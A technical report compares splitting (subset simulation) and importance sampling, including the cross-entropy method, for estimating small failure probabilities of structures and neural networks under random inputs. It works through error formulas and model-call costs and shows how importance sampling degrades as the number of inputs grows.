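# Splitting versus importance sampling for estimating small failure probabilities in high dimension

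## What is being estimated, and how can two estimators be compared fairly?

Many systems fail only rarely when their inputs vary at random, and the people who build or certify them want to know how rarely. Examples include bridges subject to earthquakes that nobody can predict in detail and image classifiers subject to camera noise. The quantity to estimate is the failure probability p, the chance that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution makes the system fail. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call such events rare when p is about one in a thousand or less. The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, running the system on random inputs and counting failures. This takes too many runs when failures are rare, and L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, name two main families of techniques for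 speeding it up, splitting and importance sampling.

Splitting breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely events, each conditional on the one before, and multiplies their estimated probabilities. It keeps the simulated inputs that came closest to failure, copies them, and moves the copies at random to look for inputs that are even closer. Engineers call a widely used version subset simulation. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes failures common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. The cross-entropy method, an adaptive form of importance sampling, fits that distribution over several rounds of sampling.

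### The failure probability

Let x be the vector of d inputs, f(x) the density of the input distribution, and s(x) a score function: a number computed for each input that rises towards failure and is zero or more when the system fails. Engineers usually work with the limit-state function, which is the same thing with its sign reversed. The failure probability is the integral

p = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} f(x) dx,

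where 1{·} equals one if the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise.

To model a building in an earthquake, Beck and Zuev divide the record of shaking into time steps, so the input is a long list of numbers, one for each load component at each step. A structural model computes the building's response from this list, for instance the sway of the top floor at every step. The building fails if the response exceeds a set limit at any moment, so the score is the largest response over the whole record minus the limit. Uncertain properties of the building, such as its stiffness, can be included as extra inputs. From here on, the unit of computation is one model call, which is one complete simulation of the building under one record.

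In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) set up the same integral for a neural network. They start from an image and perturb its pixels at random. The network computes one number (a logit) per class and picks the class with the largest. Their score is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the original class, so it is negative while the network still picks the original class and reaches zero when another class's logit equals the original's. A model call is one pass of a perturbed image through the network.

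Both cases show how much p depends on the input distribution. *ConwayNet* (2026), which takes its noise from a common benchmark of image corruptions, adds independent Gaussian noise to every colour channel of every pixel, with standard deviations from 0.08 to 1.20 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The same network has a different failure probability at each setting. When an adversary chooses the inputs, p is the wrong measure. Webb and colleagues point out that failing inputs may lie in a region so small that random noise would practically never reach it, though an adversary still might.

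The integral depends only on the sign of the score, and plain Monte Carlo uses only that sign. Splitting and the cross-entropy method also use the score's values below zero to tell near misses from safe inputs, so a badly chosen score can ruin either method without changing p. For collisions, a natural choice is the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes as common.

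### Standard normal inputs, and how many there are

Theory and software in this field mostly assume independent standard normal inputs (mean zero, variance one). This assumption loses little generality. Suppose G is a vector of such variables and T is a function for which T(G) follows the original input distribution. Then s(T(G)) is a score function of normal inputs with the same failure probability, and evaluating it takes no additional model calls.

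For a single input, if Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, Φ(G) is uniform between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse distribution function of the original input gives a variable with that input's distribution. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, apply this to pixel noise around an image x₀. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ becomes x₀ + σG, and noise uniform within ±ε of each pixel becomes x₀ + ε(2Φ(G) − 1). For correlated inputs, *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) names the two standard tools, the Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations. Earthquake records usually need neither, since engineers commonly generate them by passing normal white noise through a digital filter. Any later processing of the input is part of the score function s. For instance,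 *ConwayNet* includes in s the clipping of noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and their rounding to 8 bits.

In these coordinates the input density is proportional to exp(−‖g‖²/2), so it depends only on distance from the origin and decreases with it. The most probable failing input is therefore the one nearest the origin, which engineers call the design point. Corso and colleagues treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task from estimating p. For neural networks, Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, look for vulnerable regions with adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for a small change to an input that makes the network err. "Most probable" refers only to the density at a single point, and typical failing inputs need not lie near that point.

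The number of inputs, d, varies widely between applications. The smallest network that Webb and colleagues tested has six inputs, which describe the trajectories of two cars. A 30-second earthquake record sampled every 0.02 seconds has 1,501 inputs. The grey images of handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels, and the colour images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values. An ImageNet classifier typically takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so if the noise is independent in every value, as in *ConwayNet*, then d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528.

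### The error of plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo draws n independent inputs and reports the fraction that fail. Each draw contributes a one with probability p and a zero otherwise. Its mean is p, and since the square of a zero or a one is the number itself, its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean, is then

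δ = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Solving for n gives n = (1 − p)/(pδ²), or about 1/(pδ²) when p is small. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, that is 1/(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) = 10⁸ model calls. With p = 10⁻⁴ and the same relative error, it is 10⁶. Morio, Balesdent and colleagues (2014) use this second figure to motivate the subject in *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models*. In both cases, the run has to collect about a hundred failures.

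How long 10⁸ calls take depends on the system. Webb and colleagues ran 10¹⁰ samples through their six-input network in about three minutes, so 10⁸ would take two seconds. On a much larger image classifier, 5 million samples took about an hour, so 10⁸ would take about 20 hours for one image at one noise level. A structural simulation that takes a minute per call would need 190 years of computing.

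Neither d nor the shape of the failure region appears in the formula. Beck and Zuev stress this as the method's great strength, because plain Monte Carlo is as accurate with 150,000 inputs as with two, even when the failure region is jagged or fractal. Its only weakness is estimating rare failures, which makes it a demanding baseline for studying the effect of dimension, since any method that exploits structure to cope with rarity may lose its advantage as d grows.

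### Yardsticks

A fair comparison starts by counting model calls, since running the system usually takes most of the computing time. The count must include calls made during preparation, such as the early rounds of the cross-entropy method or a search for the design point. Calls that also return the gradient of the score need a separate count. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) notes that gradients are readily available for neural networks through back-propagation, usually at a small multiple of the computing time of an ordinary call. For an engineering code without back-propagation, approximating one gradient by finite differences takes about d further calls, which is infeasible for large d.

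Accuracy depends on random error and bias. The coefficient of variation measures random error relative to p, because an absolute error of 10⁻⁵ is negligible when p = 0.1 but ten times the true value when p = 10⁻⁶. Bias is the gap between p and the average of the estimate over many runs. Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased, and so is importance sampling, provided that its proposal distribution (the one it draws from) can produce every failing input that the input distribution can. Splitting is unbiased in an ideal version where each random move yields a perfect fresh sample, but Webb and colleagues acknowledge that real moves fall short of this.

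An unbiased estimator can still be useless in any single run. With p = 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo on a thousand calls returns zero 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns at least 0.001, which is at least a thousand times too high.

A method that makes fewer calls may still take longer to run, because methods differ in how many calls they can make at once. Plain Monte Carlo can spread all its calls across the available processors, and so can importance sampling once it has its proposal. Splitting has to finish one level before it starts the next. Tit and colleagues use an extreme version of splitting that replaces one simulated input at a time. They list as a limitation that it is sequential and therefore poorly suited to graphics processors, and they partly compensate by treating several images in parallel.

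The last criterion is whether users can tell when an estimate is bad. When plain Monte Carlo finds no failures, the user can see that the run was too short, but zero failures in a million calls still makes it very likely that p is below about three in a million. Weighted estimates are harder to interpret. The error bar normally comes from the same samples as the estimate, so a run that misses the most important failures can produce both an estimate that is too low and a narrow error bar. L'Ecuyer and colleagues observe that in rare-event problems the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, also warns of dangerous underestimates of the failure rate that are extremely hard to detect. Repeating the whole procedure from independent starts helps, but it takes more calls, and all the runs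 may miss the same region.

### Relative variance times cost

Published results seldom use the same number of model calls. Suppose that one run of a method makes c model calls on average and that its estimate has relative variance v (the square of the coefficient of variation). With C calls, one can make C/c independent runs, and their average has relative variance vc/C. Reaching a relative error δ therefore takes C = vc/δ² calls. This number depends on the method only through the product vc, which stays the same however many runs one averages.

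A method that achieves 10% relative error with 10,000 calls has a squared error times number of calls of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Another that achieves 5% with 40,000 calls has 0.0025 × 40,000 = 100, so the two are equally efficient, although the second has a smaller error and the first uses fewer calls. For plain Monte Carlo, one run is one call and the product is (1 − p)/p, which is about a million at p = 10⁻⁶, so both methods would be about ten thousand times as efficient.

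John Hammersley and David Handscomb stated the rule in 1964, and *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (Glynn and Whitt, 1992) supported and extended it with a limit theorem for large computing budgets. But averaging does not remove bias, so a method that always comes out 20% too low can score very well. L'Ecuyer and colleagues add that if computing time varies greatly between runs, its average can mislead, since a fixed budget may run out before a single run has finished.

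There is also some dispute about whether variance is the right measure of accuracy. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe it as the most common measure in importance sampling. But an estimator's variance may come mostly from events so improbable that hardly any run would include them, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that variance-based criteria can then be too strict. It proposes requiring instead that the estimate be close to p with high probability. The paper also calls variance-based criteria "safer" where they can be satisfied, and cautions that its own criterion carries a risk of underestimation. Variance-based criteria seem the better default for comparing methods whose failures may go unnoticed.

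### A linear example

One artificial problem makes the effect of dimension easy to isolate. The inputs are d independent standard normal variables, and the system fails when the first of them exceeds b = 4.753. The score function is s(x) = x₁ − b, the design point is (4.753, 0, …, 0), and

p = 1 − Φ(4.753) ≈ 10⁻⁶

whatever d is. The other d − 1 inputs have no effect on the system. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁸ calls for 10% error with two inputs or with 150,528, so if another method gets worse as d grows, the cause lies in the method and not in a rarer or more complicated failure.

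The standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so any flat failure boundary at distance 4.753 from the origin gives the same problem as this example after a rotation. Anyone who knew that only x₁ matters could solve it with a table of Φ, so the test is fair only if the methods do not receive that information. Linear problems of this kind are a standard first test. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) begins with one in two dimensions, where one can choose the failure probability and then solve for the threshold, and moves on to a more realistic case with a thousand inputs. Tit and colleagues use a linear score with Gaussian noise as their idealised case because it lets them draw exact fresh samples above any score level. Linear problems are also easy because they have a single failure region and a score that rises steadily towards it, so good results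 on them are weak evidence about systems that can fail in several unrelated ways.

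## How does each method work, and how many model calls does it need in good conditions?

The linear example with p = 10⁻⁶ suits both families of methods. Several quantities that a practitioner would normally have to estimate are also known exactly, so the example shows roughly the best that each method can do.

### Splitting, level by level

Choose rising score levels t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ = 0. An input that fails has also passed every lower level, so

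p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where p₁ is the probability of reaching level t₁ and each later pⱼ is the probability that an input above level tⱼ₋₁ is also above tⱼ. Six factors of one in ten make one in a million, and estimating a probability of one in ten takes only a few thousand samples. The difficulty lies in producing random inputs that are already above a high level.

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris introduced splitting in the early 1950s. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck applied the same factorisation to a fixed vector of inputs in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), using Markov chains to sample above each level. They demonstrated it on a linear oscillator driven by white noise and on a five-storey building in an earthquake. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber write in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*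 (2011) that rare-event specialists overlooked this work because Au and Beck drew no connection with splitting. As a result, the same algorithm is called both splitting and subset simulation.

Subset simulation runs as follows.

1. Draw N particles from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level so that a chosen fraction p₀ of the particles, usually one tenth, lies above it.
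3. Discard the particles below the level. The p₀N survivors are random draws from the input distribution restricted to scores above the level.
4. Start a Markov chain at each survivor and run it for 1/p₀ − 1 moves. Every position along the chain counts as a particle, which brings the population back to N.
5. Set the next level from the new scores in the same way, and continue until at least a fraction p₀ of the population fails.

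If the m-th population meets this condition, the estimate is p₀ᵐ⁻¹ times the fraction of that population that fails. The first population needs N model calls. Each later one needs (1 − p₀)N, because the survivors already have scores.

For standard normal inputs, Guyader and colleagues use a particularly simple Markov chain move. From a particle at x, draw a vector w of fresh standard normal variables and propose

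x′ = (x + σw)/√(1 + σ²).

If x is standard normal, then x + σw has variance 1 + σ² in each coordinate, and dividing by √(1 + σ²) brings the variance back to one. The move therefore preserves the input distribution. One model call gives the score of x′. If the score is above the current level, the particle moves to x′. Otherwise it stays, and the chain records the old position again. The survivors already follow the right distribution, so the chains need no warm-up period.

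The new particles resemble the old ones if the step size σ is too small or too large. With small steps, most proposals succeed but the particle hardly moves, while with large steps, most proposals fall below the level and the particle stays where it is. Au and Beck's original move treats each input separately because of the high dimension, and Beck and Zuev suggest tuning its step size so that 30% to 50% of the proposals succeed.

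Splitting can work without Markov chains if the system evolves in time. Suppose a simulated building's response first exceeds the current level 12 seconds into the earthquake. We can keep the shaking up to that moment and redraw the rest. The new record is also certain to exceed the level, and the computer has to simulate only the remaining seconds. Beck and Zuev describe this version as slightly more efficient than the one with Markov chains. However, it cannot vary uncertain properties of the building, because each copy has to continue with the stiffness its parent started with. It also doesn't work for static inputs such as a noisy image.

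### The error of subset simulation

Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, restate the error formula that Au and Beck derived. The squared coefficient of variation is approximately a sum over levels,

δ² ≈ Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)(1 + γⱼ)/(pⱼN).

Without γⱼ, each term is the squared relative error of plain Monte Carlo for a probability pⱼ. The terms add because the relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances.

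The term γⱼ accounts for the resemblance between particles on the same chain:

γⱼ = 2 Σₖ (1 − kp₀) ρⱼ(k), with k running from 1 to 1/p₀ − 1.

Here ρⱼ(k) is the correlation, for two particles k moves apart, between whether one has reached the next level and whether the other has. At the first level the particles are independent, so γ₁ is zero. With p₀ = 0.1, each later chain holds ten particles. If no proposal ever succeeded, all ten would be identical, every ρⱼ(k) would be one, and γⱼ would be 2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 9. The factor 1 + γⱼ would then be ten, so N particles would be equivalent to only the N/10 survivors they came from. Beck and Zuev report γⱼ values of about 3 for well-tuned moves, which makes N particles equivalent to about N/4 independent ones. If the correlation decays geometrically along the chain, a γⱼ of 3 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between neighbours.

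The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats different chains, and the errors at different levels, as independent, although the survivors of one level are the starting points for the next. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that it understates the true error in most cases. If the errors at all levels were perfectly correlated, the coefficients of variation would add instead of their squares, and δ² would be m times as large for m equal levels. The estimate also has a bias of order 1/N, which is negligible next to the random error.

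The choice of p₀ matters less. For a fixed total number of particles and a fixed γ, δ² is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²), which equals 1.70 at p₀ = 0.1, 1.54 at 0.2 and 1.61 at 0.3. The usual value of 0.1 therefore gives a δ² within about 10% of the minimum. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a study that found similar efficiency for p₀ between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Replacing one particle at a time

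In the ideal case, the user can draw fresh independent samples above any level. Bréhier (2015) recalls in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* that the variance for a given number of levels is then smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, and that the squared relative error falls towards ln(1/p)/N as the number of levels grows. Guyader and colleagues reach this limit with an algorithm that discards only the worst particle at each step.

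Their algorithm starts with N random particles. It takes the lowest score as the current level, removes the particle that has it, and puts in a new particle drawn from above that level. It repeats this until the lowest score is in the failure region. Each replacement passes a level that N − 1 of the N particles exceed, so after R replacements the estimate is

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)ᴿ.

If the score varies continuously, the distribution of R does not depend on the system. We can replace each score with minus the logarithm of the probability that a random input scores higher. This keeps the particles in the same order and makes their scores exponential variables with mean one, with the failure boundary at ln(1/p). The lowest of N such variables is 1/N on average. Once an exponential variable exceeds a given value, the excess is also exponential with mean one, so after each replacement the N particles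 have the same distribution as at the start, shifted up to the new level. The level therefore rises by 1/N on average each time, and R follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). The ideal estimate is therefore unbiased, and its squared relative error is exactly p^(−1/N) − 1, or about ln(1/p)/N.

The same argument gives a 95% confidence interval from p̂/c to p̂c, where c = exp(2√(ln(1/p̂)/N)). For p̂ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 100, c is about 2.1.

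In practice, the algorithm can't draw a fresh sample above a high level, so it copies one of the remaining particles at random and applies T Markov chain moves to the copy. A run with N particles therefore takes about TN ln(1/p) model calls after the first N. Guyader and colleagues tested this with T = 20 on a detector of digital watermarks, where a failure is a false alarm on an unmarked file. The input had 20 dimensions, and a closed formula gave the true probability, 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. For population sizes from 100 to 5,000, the spread of the estimates over 100 runs agreed closely with the theory for the ideal algorithm. By that theory, 100 particles give a relative error of about 50% with about 48,000 calls, and 5,000 particles give about 7% with 2.4 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than four trillion calls for an error of 7%.

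The agreement is a little surprising. The step size in this test was σ = 0.3, so even if the level never blocked a move, each coordinate of the copy would still have a correlation of 0.42 with its starting value after 20 moves. Guyader and colleagues call their example extremely regular and expect the agreement to fail elsewhere.

Tit and colleagues objected that replacing particles one at a time makes for a long sequential computation. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, partly solved this problem. In the ideal case, each particle moves toward failure independently and needs about ln(1/p) moves to reach it, or about 14 when p is one in a million. One can therefore divide the particles into groups, run the groups on different processors, and add up the replacements as if they came from a single population. This shortens the waiting time without changing the total number of calls. Walter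 advises at least ten particles per group, since each replacement starts as a copy of another particle in its group.

### Importance sampling and the perfect proposal

Importance sampling draws n inputs from a proposal distribution with density q and estimates

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0} w(xᵢ), where w(x) = f(x)/q(x).

If the proposal produces some failing input ten times as often as the input distribution does, that input counts for a tenth. The squared coefficient of variation is

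δ² = (1/n) (E[1{s(X) ≥ 0} w(X)²]/p² − 1),

with X drawn from q. The ratio in the brackets, the relative second moment, measures how good the proposal is. It can never be less than one. If q is the input distribution itself, all weights are one, the ratio is 1/p, and the formula reduces to the one for plain Monte Carlo.

A ratio of exactly one is possible in theory. Take the input distribution restricted to the failure region,

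q*(x) = 1{s(x) ≥ 0} f(x)/p.

Every draw from q* fails, and every weight is f(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single sample would give the failure probability exactly. But computing the weight requires p, which is what we are trying to estimate.

The particles that have reached failure by the end of a splitting run are approximately samples from q*. They show where the failing inputs lie, but weighting them requires p. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, point out that Bayesian statistics has the same difficulty. If the failure indicator is treated as the likelihood, q* is the posterior distribution and p is its normalising constant, the evidence.

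What remains is to choose a density that is easy to sample and to evaluate and that resembles q*. The classic choice in standard normal coordinates is to move the centre of the normal distribution from the origin to the design point u*, leaving its covariance alone. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(‖u*‖²/2 − u*·x).

In the linear example, the weight is exp(b²/2 − bx₁). Half of all draws now fail. A draw on the failure boundary has a weight of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and one a unit further out has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. The estimate's error comes entirely from this variation in weight among the failures and from the zeros for the other half of the draws.

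The relative second moment has a closed form. Since f(x)²/q(x) equals f(x) exp(b²/2 − bx₁), the expectation reduces to an integral over the first coordinate, from b upwards. Completing the square in the exponent gives e^(b²)Φ(−2b), so the ratio is

e^(b²) Φ(−2b)/p².

For b = 4.753, the numerator is about 6.5 × 10⁹ times 9.9 × 10⁻²², or 6.4 × 10⁻¹², and dividing by p² gives 6.4. For large b the ratio is close to 1.25b, so it grows very slowly as failures become rarer.

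A user who knows the design point could also skip the sampling and use the first-order reliability method, which is long established in engineering. It replaces the failure boundary with a flat one through the design point and estimates the failure probability as 1 − Φ(‖u*‖). This estimate is exact in the linear example but gets worse as the boundary becomes more curved. Uribe and colleagues note that it also gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Importance sampling from the same point corrects for the curvature but introduces some random error.

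Proposals can be even better when they use the physics of the problem. For linear structures under Gaussian loads, Au and Beck built one from the separate events of crossing the limit at each time step. Beck and Zuev give its relative error as α/√n, with α close to one however small p is, so about a hundred samples give an error of 10%, even though the load history may have thousands of inputs. The method needs the response to be linear so that an engineer can work out in advance what load pushes the structure over the limit at a given moment.

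### The cross-entropy method, round by round

When nobody knows where the failures are, the cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal by sampling. A tutorial that Pieter-Tjerk de Boer wrote with Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein presents it as a general approach to both optimisation and rare-event simulation. The user picks a family of densities q(x; v), for example normal distributions whose mean and covariance make up the parameters v. The aim is the member of the family closest to q*, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence,

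D = ∫ q*(x) ln(q*(x)/q(x; v)) dx.

Only the term with ln q(x; v) depends on v, so minimising D is the same as maximising the average of ln q(x; v) over failing inputs. The unknown p only scales this average by a constant, so it does not affect which v is best. We can therefore fit a density to q* without being able to evaluate q*.

The fit still requires failing inputs, and early on there are none. As in splitting, the solution is to use a series of easier targets. Uribe and colleagues describe the standard version, which works as follows in this report's notation.

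1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, q(x; vₖ), and compute their scores. The first proposal is usually the input distribution.
2. Find the score τₖ that a fraction ρ of the samples exceeds, with ρ usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If τₖ comes out above zero, set it to zero.
3. Give each sample above τₖ, the so-called elite, its importance weight, and give every other sample zero: Wᵢ = 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ τₖ} f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ; vₖ).
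4. Choose the next parameters vₖ₊₁ to maximise Σᵢ Wᵢ ln q(xᵢ; v).
5. If τₖ was below zero, start another round. Otherwise, draw a final sample from the last fitted proposal and compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate from it.

For a normal family, the maximum in step 4 has an explicit solution. The new mean is the weighted average of the elite samples,

μ = Σᵢ Wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ,

and the new covariance is their weighted covariance about μ. The weights make the fit aim at the input distribution above the threshold. Without them it would describe wherever the previous proposal happened to put its samples.

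With ρ = 0.1, the standard version discards 90% of its model calls when it fits the density. The improved cross-entropy method uses them by replacing the sharp failure indicator with a smooth one. One choice, given by Uribe and colleagues, is Φ(s(x)/h), which is near one for inputs well inside the failure region, near zero for inputs far outside it, and in between for near misses. As the width h shrinks to zero, this function approaches the sharp indicator.

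Each round now lowers h instead of raising a threshold. The method picks h so that the weights, including the smooth factor, have a chosen coefficient of variation, which keeps the target from changing too much in one step. Choosing h needs no model calls, because the scores are already known. All N samples contribute to the fit. The rounds end when the smooth function is close enough to the indicator, as measured by the coefficient of variation of their ratio. The Technical University of Munich's software page *Cross Entropy Method and Improved Cross Entropy Method* lists a 2019 paper by Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub on the improved version.

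### How the two methods climb

The cross-entropy method and splitting both approach failure through a series of levels chosen from the observed scores. In the linear example, one can calculate these levels exactly for a very large sample. Suppose the cross-entropy method fits only the mean of a normal proposal, and p₀ and ρ are both 0.1.

| Step | Splitting: level reached by x₁ | Cross-entropy: threshold for x₁ | Cross-entropy: mean of the next proposal |
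|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 4.75 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 4.26 | – | – |
| 6 | 4.75 | – | – |

Splitting chooses its levels so that each is ten times rarer to exceed than the last. The cross-entropy method starts the same way, but its second threshold is about 80 times rarer to exceed than its first, and its third more than 500 times rarer than its second. Splitting takes smaller steps because its particles follow the input distribution above the current level, where the density falls steeply, so most lie just above it. The cross-entropy method samples from a normal distribution centred above the level with its full spread, so the best tenth of its samples lie much further out.

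The methods also differ in how early errors affect the estimate. In splitting, the estimate is a product of one factor per level, so a 20% error at the second level carries through to the final answer. In the cross-entropy method, the early rounds only choose a proposal, so they can be fairly crude. The estimate comes from the final sample and is unbiased even if the normal proposal is poorly chosen, although its variance may be large.

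In exchange, the cross-entropy method depends on a formula for the proposal density. A normal proposal is always ellipsoidal, and the weights must correct for every difference between it and q*. Splitting represents the distribution above a level by a population of particles, which can take whatever shape the failure region has and needs no weights.

Even in the linear example, the choice of family can cause trouble if the method fits the variance as well as the mean. Failing inputs have x₁ values clustered just above 4.753, with a variance of only 0.036, and in a large sample the fitted normal takes on this variance. But whenever the proposal's variance in x₁ is below one half, f(x)²/q(x) grows without limit as x₁ increases, and the estimator has infinite variance. A typical run would not reveal this, because a few hundred draws would seldom include an x₁ above 5.5. Failing inputs above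 that value account for only 2% of p, so most estimates would be good and slightly too low. The variance therefore exaggerates the practical error here, as critics of variance-based criteria say it can. Fitting only the mean avoids the problem.

### The cost on the linear example

Ideal splitting with p₀ = 0.1 has six levels, each contributing 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. For a relative error of 10%, 54/N must equal 0.01, so N = 5,400. The first level takes 5,400 model calls and each of the other five takes 4,860, for a total of 29,700.

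With real Markov chains and γ = 3 from the second level onwards, the sum is 9/N + 5 × 36/N = 189/N, so subset simulation needs 18,900 particles and about 104,000 calls. Beck and Zuev use a simpler formula that applies γ = 3 to all levels. They find subset simulation about 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at this probability, which corresponds to 125,000 calls. If the errors at the six levels were perfectly correlated, subset simulation would need about 600,000 calls.

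The version that replaces the worst particle needs about 1,380 particles and 19,100 replacements for a 10% error, because ln(1/p) is 13.8. That would be 20,500 model calls if each replacement were a perfect fresh sample that took one call. With T = 20 moves per replacement, the total is 383,000 calls.

A normal proposal centred at the design point has a relative second moment of 6.4, so δ² = 5.4/n and 540 calls are enough for δ = 0.1. The cross-entropy method has to find its centre first. With 1,000 samples in each of the four rounds in the table above, which is ample for two inputs, it needs 4,000 calls before the final sample. The mean it finds, 4.95, gives almost the same second moment as the design point.

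| Method | Conditions | Model calls for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | none | 100,000,000 |
| Worst-particle splitting | 20 moves per replacement | 383,000 |
| Subset simulation | γ = 3 after the first level | 104,000 |
| Subset simulation | perfect fresh samples | 29,700 |
| Worst-particle splitting | perfect fresh samples | 20,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | four rounds of 1,000, mean only | 4,540 |
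| Importance sampling | design point known | 540 |

The two practical figures for splitting rest on different assumptions, so they do not show that subset simulation is the better variant. The figure of 383,000 is for a variant that treats the position after 20 moves as an independent sample and discards the positions in between. Subset simulation keeps all of those positions and accounts for their correlation through γ, using a formula that tends to be optimistic.

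Well-aimed importance sampling needs far fewer calls than either, about 40 times fewer than even ideal splitting. The advantage grows when failures are rarer or the user wants more precision. At p = 10⁻¹², a proposal at the design point needs about 810 calls, while ideal subset simulation needs about 118,000 because its number of calls rises with the square of ln(1/p). For an error of 1%, every level of splitting needs a hundred times as many particles, which brings the ideal total to about 3 million calls. The cross-entropy method needs only about 58,000, because it can keep its early rounds the same size and enlarge only the final sample.

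Importance sampling weights can be computed even when the score function is a black box, because each weight is a ratio of two input densities that the user knows. The cross-entropy method also needs only scores from the system. Guyader and colleagues set importance sampling aside on the grounds that nobody can compute the weights in this case, which seems too strong. The difficulty with a black box is that the user doesn't know where the failures are, so the main question is how many model calls it takes to find a sampling density that reaches them.

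If a gradient is available, finding the design point on a linear boundary takes almost no computation. The gradient of the score at the origin points directly at the design point, and the distance to it is −s(0) divided by the gradient's length. Without back-propagation, the gradient would have to come from finite differences, which for an image with 150,528 inputs would take five times as many model calls as the whole ideal splitting run.

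If the centre lies on the right axis but at a distance of 3 instead of 4.753, the number of calls needed for a 10% error in the estimate rises from 540 to about 3,500. At a distance of 6, it is about 1,100. An error to the side is worse. If the centre is off by a distance c in the inputs that have no effect on the system, the relative second moment grows by a factor of e^(c²). The number of calls rises to about 1,600 for c = 1, about 35,000 for c = 2, which is more than ideal splitting needs, and about 5 million for c = 3. Because c combines the errors in all the irrelevant inputs, a very small error in each is enough to make c large when there are many of them.

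## Why does importance sampling deteriorate as the number of inputs grows?

On the linear example, importance sampling needs 540 model calls regardless of the number of inputs. The proposal centred at the design point differs from the input distribution only in x₁, so the other d − 1 inputs cancel out of the weight, and the relative second moment is 6.4 whether there are two inputs or 150,528. Importance sampling deteriorates as the number of inputs grows when the proposal also differs from the input distribution in inputs that do not affect failure, even if each difference would be negligible by itself.

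### A small error in every input

Keep the centre at the design point, but let the proposal give each irrelevant input a standard deviation of σ instead of one. Each of these inputs now contributes a factor f(x)/q(x) to the weight. Since the inputs are independent, the second moment of the whole weight is a product with one term per input, and each irrelevant input's term is

∫ f(x)²/q(x) dx = σ²/√(2σ² − 1).

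This factor equals one for σ = 1 and is larger for any other value. At σ = 1.1 it is only 1.0154, but a hundred such inputs multiply the second moment by 4.6, and a thousand by about 4 million. The table gives the number of model calls needed for a 10% error as a result.

| Irrelevant inputs | σ = 1 | σ = 1.1 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 650 | 750 |
| 100 | 540 | 2,900 | 10,700 |
| 300 | 540 | 63,000 | 3.1 million |
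| 1,000 | 540 | 2.8 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million calls, and importance sampling with σ = 1.1 needs as many once there are about 780 irrelevant inputs. A proposal that is too narrow increases the variance more than one that is too wide by the same amount, because it rarely produces outlying values and has to give them very large weights. If σ² is one half or less, the integral diverges, and a single irrelevant input sampled this way makes the variance infinite.

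For σ close to one, k irrelevant inputs multiply the second moment by roughly exp(2k(σ − 1)²). For an ImageNet image with 150,528 inputs, σ would have to be within about 0.2% of one for every input to keep this factor below three. At σ = 1.1, the factor would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

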